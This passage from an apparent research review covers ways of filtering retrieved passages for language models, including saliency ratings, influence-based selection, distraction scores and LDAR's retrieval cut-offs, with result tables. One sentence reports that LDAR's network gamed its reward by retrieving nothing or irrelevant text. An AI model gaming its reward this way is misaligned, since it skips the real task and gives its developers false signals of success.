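Chan and colleagues also asked ten people to rate 23 high-saliency and 23 low-saliency graphs. For each graph, the raters saw three randomly chosen paths and scored how useful each path was for reaching the model's answer, from 0 (not useful) to 2 (definitely useful). The average scores were 0.929 for high-saliency graphs and 0.935 for low-saliency ones.

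The equal ratings are weak evidence about whole graphs, because three paths may not represent a graph with hundreds. Agreement between raters was also low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

A second study avoided the sampling problem by having people rate the paths with the highest, median and lowest saliency for 50 questions. The average ratings were 1.09, 1.22 and 1.06, respectively. But the model answered half of these questions wrongly. A high fine score for a wrong answer means that the path counts against that answer, whereas the raters scored how much the path supported it. Pooling right and wrong answers could therefore hide a relationship between saliency and ratings. When the model was right, the highest-saliency paths averaged 1.30 and the lowest-saliency paths 1.18, a small difference given how much the ratings varied.

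A high saliency score is therefore not evidence that a person would find a fact relevant. Filtering for facts that look relevant may keep different facts than filtering for those that improve predictions.

### Predicting which passages will help

Filtering passages before a model reads them leaves the model unchanged, unlike masking its attention heads. The closest recent equivalent of SalKG comes from Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They score each passage $c_i$ in a set $C$ by leaving it out:

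$$\phi_i = v(C) - v(C \setminus c_i)$$

where $v$ is minus the loss on the correct answer. A small BERT-based selector learns to predict these scores, and the system keeps passages with a positive prediction. Deng and colleagues remove duplicates before scoring, since each copy would otherwise get a score near zero.

Two of their eight datasets have a fixed set of answers, like classification tasks. The task in FEVER is to judge whether claims are true, and TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. The table gives accuracy with ten retrieved Wikipedia passages.

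| Passages | FEVER, Llama-3-8B | FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA, Llama-3-8B | TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.52% | 79.61% | 30.11% | 27.01% |
| All ten | 90.76% | 91.14% | 27.05% | 23.26% |
| Chosen by the selector | 91.39% | 92.98% | 30.97% | 28.77% |
| Chosen with the correct answers | 94.58% | 94.63% | 32.09% | 28.56% |

On TruthfulQA, adding passages lowered accuracy, but accuracy with the selector was higher than with no passages. On FEVER, the selector's gain over using all ten passages was 16% of the oracle's gain with Llama and 53% with Qwen. The selector beat the oracle in the last column, which is possible because leave-one-out scores don't account for how passages interact.

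On another dataset, with ten passages per question, selection cut the total time from 320 to 253 milliseconds because the large model had less text to process. Selection would save much less time with a BERT-sized classifier, since the selector is about as large as the classifier and has to process every passage. The selector also needs separate training for each task.

*Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (2026) argues that small models can't filter reliably, because judging whether one word is relevant may require understanding the whole sentence. It recommends leaving filtering to the large model. Deng and colleagues' results show that a small selector can still help. The gate in *ReFilter* also helped. The system lost less performance than competing methods when irrelevant medical text replaced 33% or 66% of the retrieved material.

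### Measuring and training against distraction

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, score how likely an irrelevant passage is to mislead a language model. They ask the model to answer a question $q$ from passage $p$, or to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The score is

$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

Computing the score takes one forward pass and no generated text. Across seven models, adding a passage that scored below 0.2 to one that contained the answer lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points. Adding a passage that scored above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. Even Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, lost 5.9 points when the added passage scored above 0.8.

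The score can't serve as a filter by itself, because a passage that contains the answer also makes "NO-RESPONSE" unlikely. Amiraz and colleagues first used the known answers to exclude such passages. They also found that the irrelevant passages a stronger search system ranks highest are more distracting than those a weaker system ranks highest.

The score is more useful for choosing training examples. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions with five passages each. Half of the examples had one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, and the other half had five distracting passages. The table shows accuracy on other questions from the same dataset.

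| Fine-tuning | No relevant passage | Relevant passage present | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Ordinary search results | 21.0% | 62.4% | 46.9% |
| Highly distracting passages | 32.0% | 59.8% | 49.4% |

Compared with training on ordinary search results, training on distracting passages raised the score by 11 points when no relevant passage was present and lowered it by 2.6 points when one was. Similarly, random text hurt INJECT less, but good evidence also helped it less. Training on distracting passages requires no extra computation at prediction time, but it doesn't help every task. Deng and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned to withstand irrelevant passages, and its accuracy on FEVER and TruthfulQA was almost the same as without that training.

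### Choosing how much to retrieve

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context*, train a small network to decide how much of a long document a language model should read. Their system, LDAR, receives only the similarity between the question and each passage. It picks a lower and an upper cut-off, and the language model reads every passage whose similarity falls between them. Training rewards cut-offs that lead to correct answers. Letting the network accept or reject each passage separately worked less well, because it ended up keeping nearly everything.

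On documents of about 128,000 tokens, LDAR averaged 61.6 over four tasks with open models, compared with 43.7 for reading the whole document and 54.7 for reading the five best passages after reordering. With closed models such as GPT-4o, LDAR averaged 76.2, compared with 70.0 for the whole document and 64.4 for the five passages. LDAR used about 25% of the text with open models and 52% with closed ones, so the best amount depends on how well a model performs when given irrelevant text.

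On one task, open models took 3.9 seconds per question with LDAR and 15.4 with the whole document. With closed models, LDAR saved only 0.2 seconds. It was weaker on questions that the document couldn't answer, which the models should have refused. On these, open models scored 64.3 with LDAR and 84.9 with only the most similar passage. Shim and colleagues didn't train on this task because the network learned to get its reward by retrieving nothing or irrelevant text.

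### Filtering in stance detection

Several recent stance detectors filter knowledge by relevance. *MSME* (2025) uses a language model to discard retrieved items that are irrelevant to the text. *Logical Data Augmentation for Debiased Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (Cheng, Hao and Shi, 2026) uses topic modelling and a language model to filter and summarise Wikipedia text. *Exploring Knowledge Filtering for Retrieval-Augmented Discriminative Tasks* (Qiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a step that combines predictions, which is similar to SalKG's approach.

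Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *PiKGL*. Their system finds news reports related to a post and its target, turns them into a graph, and weights each item by its distance from the post and from inferences about the target. A fine-tuned LLaMA-8B then predicts the stance. The researchers added the parts one at a time and measured macro-F1 on P-Stance and EZ-Stance, a set of English tweets with targets absent from training.

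| Knowledge given to the model | P-Stance | EZ-Stance, claims as targets | EZ-Stance, noun phrases as targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.93 | 86.71 | 66.87 |
| All retrieved news | 85.21 | 88.04 | 67.69 |
| Three most relevant news texts | 85.71 | 88.92 | 68.09 |
| News as a graph | 85.87 | 89.14 | 68.16 |
| Graph with learned weights | 87.28 | 91.33 | 69.64 |
| Full system | 87.37 | 91.62 | 70.06 |

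Even unfiltered news raised the scores slightly, perhaps because the model trained with it. Keeping only the three most relevant texts added another 0.4 to 0.9 points. The learned weights produced the largest single gain, 1.4 to 2.2 points, but that step also added a graph network and another encoder. Running the same networks with equal weights would show how much of the gain comes from filtering.

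Building the graph takes about 18.1 seconds per post, and prediction takes another 0.96 seconds. Processing 10,000 posts one at a time would take more than two days, compared with under 12 minutes for a specialised classifier that needs 70 milliseconds per post.
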